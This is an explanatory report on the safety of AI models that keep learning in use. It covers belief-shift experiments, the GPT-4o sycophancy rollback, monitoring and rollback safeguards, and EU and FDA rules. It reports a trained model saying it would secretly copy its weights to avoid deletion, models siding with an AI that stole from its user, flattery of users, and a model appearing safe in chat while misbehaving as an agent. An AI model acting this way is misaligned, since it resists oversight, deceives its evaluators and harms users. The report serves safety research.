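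This was deliberate training on large amounts of harmful text. Training on correct medical advice alone barely changed the model's answers about its own interests. The model appeared to refuse harmful requests less often, 79% of the time instead of 87%, but the difference was within the noise. Ordinary updates are probably much less dangerous than the table suggests, but a developer who trains a model on user data does not fully control what that data contains.

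Even a new fact can change how a model behaves. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* (2026) describes training Qwen3-32B on 6,903 invented documents about a research consortium that declares in 2027 that advanced language models are moral persons. On 50 questions about an AI that had stolen money from its user, the share of answers siding with the AI rose from almost zero to 38%. Putting a summary of the fact in the prompt raised the share even more.

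The researcher then had another model question the trained model in seven scenarios, five times each. In an interview about AI welfare, the trained model called itself a moral person, although the invented report covered only other models. In one run it said it would secretly copy its weights to avoid deletion. In five workplace scenarios, including a planned shutdown, it behaved much like the original. The seventh scenario gave no useful comparison because of a habit of inventing tool results. The new belief apparently affected behavior only when something in the conversation triggered it, so a general safety test could easily have missed it.

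### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of user feedback helping to make a widely used model worse. OpenAI trained and tested the new version before releasing it to everyone, rather than letting the model learn continuously, but the problem still reached users.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the changes' effects.

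The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the positive results and finished the release on Friday, April 25. The problem was clear by Sunday, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

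The tests did not cover the behavior that changed, so running them more often would not have helped. The user trial had the same weakness as the new reward, since both favored answers people liked. Faster updates would have made the problem worse. At Cursor's pace of roughly one update every two hours, OpenAI could have released about 24 more versions in the two days before it recognized the problem, each trained partly on reactions to the previous one.

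### Which safeguards have developers tried?

Developers already use gated updates, in which a new version must pass tests before release. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, let some users try versions early, and block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability even when user trials look good. This testing delays releases because expert testers spend significant time with each version, which is possible every few weeks but not every two hours.

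Repeated tests work best when they compare the model with a fixed reference version and run with reasoning both on and off. They should report each trait separately, because Kaplan found that one overall score could hide a large shift in a single trait. They should also cover more than chat questions. In a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Kaplan summarizes, further safety training made a misaligned model look good in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

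The Oxford essay warns that a model could learn from the tests themselves. Testing a frozen copy mostly avoids this. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a more ambitious plan, in which evaluators would let copies learn from simulated users over many sessions and pause the learning at intervals to test them. The results would be used to train a monitor that predicts how a live system will change. The live system could pause or undo its learning when those predictions became unreliable.

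Nobody has yet tried the full plan on a general-purpose system, and it may not work. If tiny differences in experience grow into large differences in behavior, as in weather forecasting, predictions will fail beyond a short horizon. Simulated users may also fail to produce some of the bad habits that real users could. To find out how serious these obstacles are, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose starting with today's systems that learn through prompts and notes.

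Version records are useful only if the public name changes when the model does. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. For a model that learns in use, the developer would also need to record what data went into each update. Storing every version of one shared model is affordable, but the space needed grows quickly with personal copies. Saving a 52-megabyte adapter every day for a million users would take about 19 petabytes a year.

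Rolling back to an earlier version worked for GPT-4o, but a rollback also removes anything useful the model has learned since that version. If the fault went unnoticed for months, the developer has to either lose months of learning or retrain on filtered records, and neither option undoes the effects of bad advice that users have already followed.

Freezing a model's original weights to protect its safety training does not keep the model safe while a trained adapter is in use. Kaplan's harmful training changed only a LoRA adapter, and the model's behavior still shifted. The Oxford essay suggests separating stable parts that control safe behavior from parts that learn. For this to work, the design would have to stop the learning parts from overriding the protected ones, and nobody yet knows how to build that reliably.

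Filtering the training data is another option. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that examples with large gradients did the most to pull models back toward their behavior before safety training. Training on examples with moderate gradients preserved more of the safety training, and the model still learned the task. This method took 51% more computation.

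A developer can also limit how far each version's outputs move from the approved version's, measured for instance by KL divergence, but the average change can be small even when the change on rare, dangerous requests is large. Monitoring internal activations looks more promising, since it detected the change that reasoning hid in Kaplan's experiments. Monitoring requires access to the weights, and outside evaluators of closed models would need the developer to grant that access.

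### What do existing rules require?

The EU's AI Act has two provisions for systems that keep learning, but both apply only to high-risk systems, such as remote biometric identification and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. One, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Developers must eliminate the risk of these loops or reduce it as far as possible, and mitigate any that remain.

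The second provision concerns substantial modifications, which normally require a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, as SpringLex (2024) reproduces it, changes through learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the first assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the first assessment must have covered those changes.

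Neither provision has much practical force yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the main high-risk requirements, including Article 15, until December 2, 2027 for systems in listed high-risk uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement does not list the part of the Act that contains Article 43, but that article matters little until the high-risk classification applies. Most systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption does not specify whether months of learning would count as such a change.

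The rules fit general-purpose assistants poorly. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that their intended purpose and risk category are harder to determine, and that customers as well as the original developer may modify them. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research center, proposes using changes in behavior to decide when a modified model counts as new. That would require tests precise enough to distinguish a real change in behavior from noise.

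The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar idea for medical devices. Its final guidance of August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, their likely effects, and the methods for developing, testing and introducing them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission each time.

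Specifying changes in advance suits a device with a narrow job. The manufacturer of a program that reads X-rays could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and require each version to match the old one's accuracy on a fixed set of cases. A general assistant's developer cannot list everything the assistant might learn, and unintended changes such as emergent misalignment would not appear in a plan. But the developer could commit in advance to an update procedure, including which data it may use, which tests every version must pass and what result would trigger a rollback.
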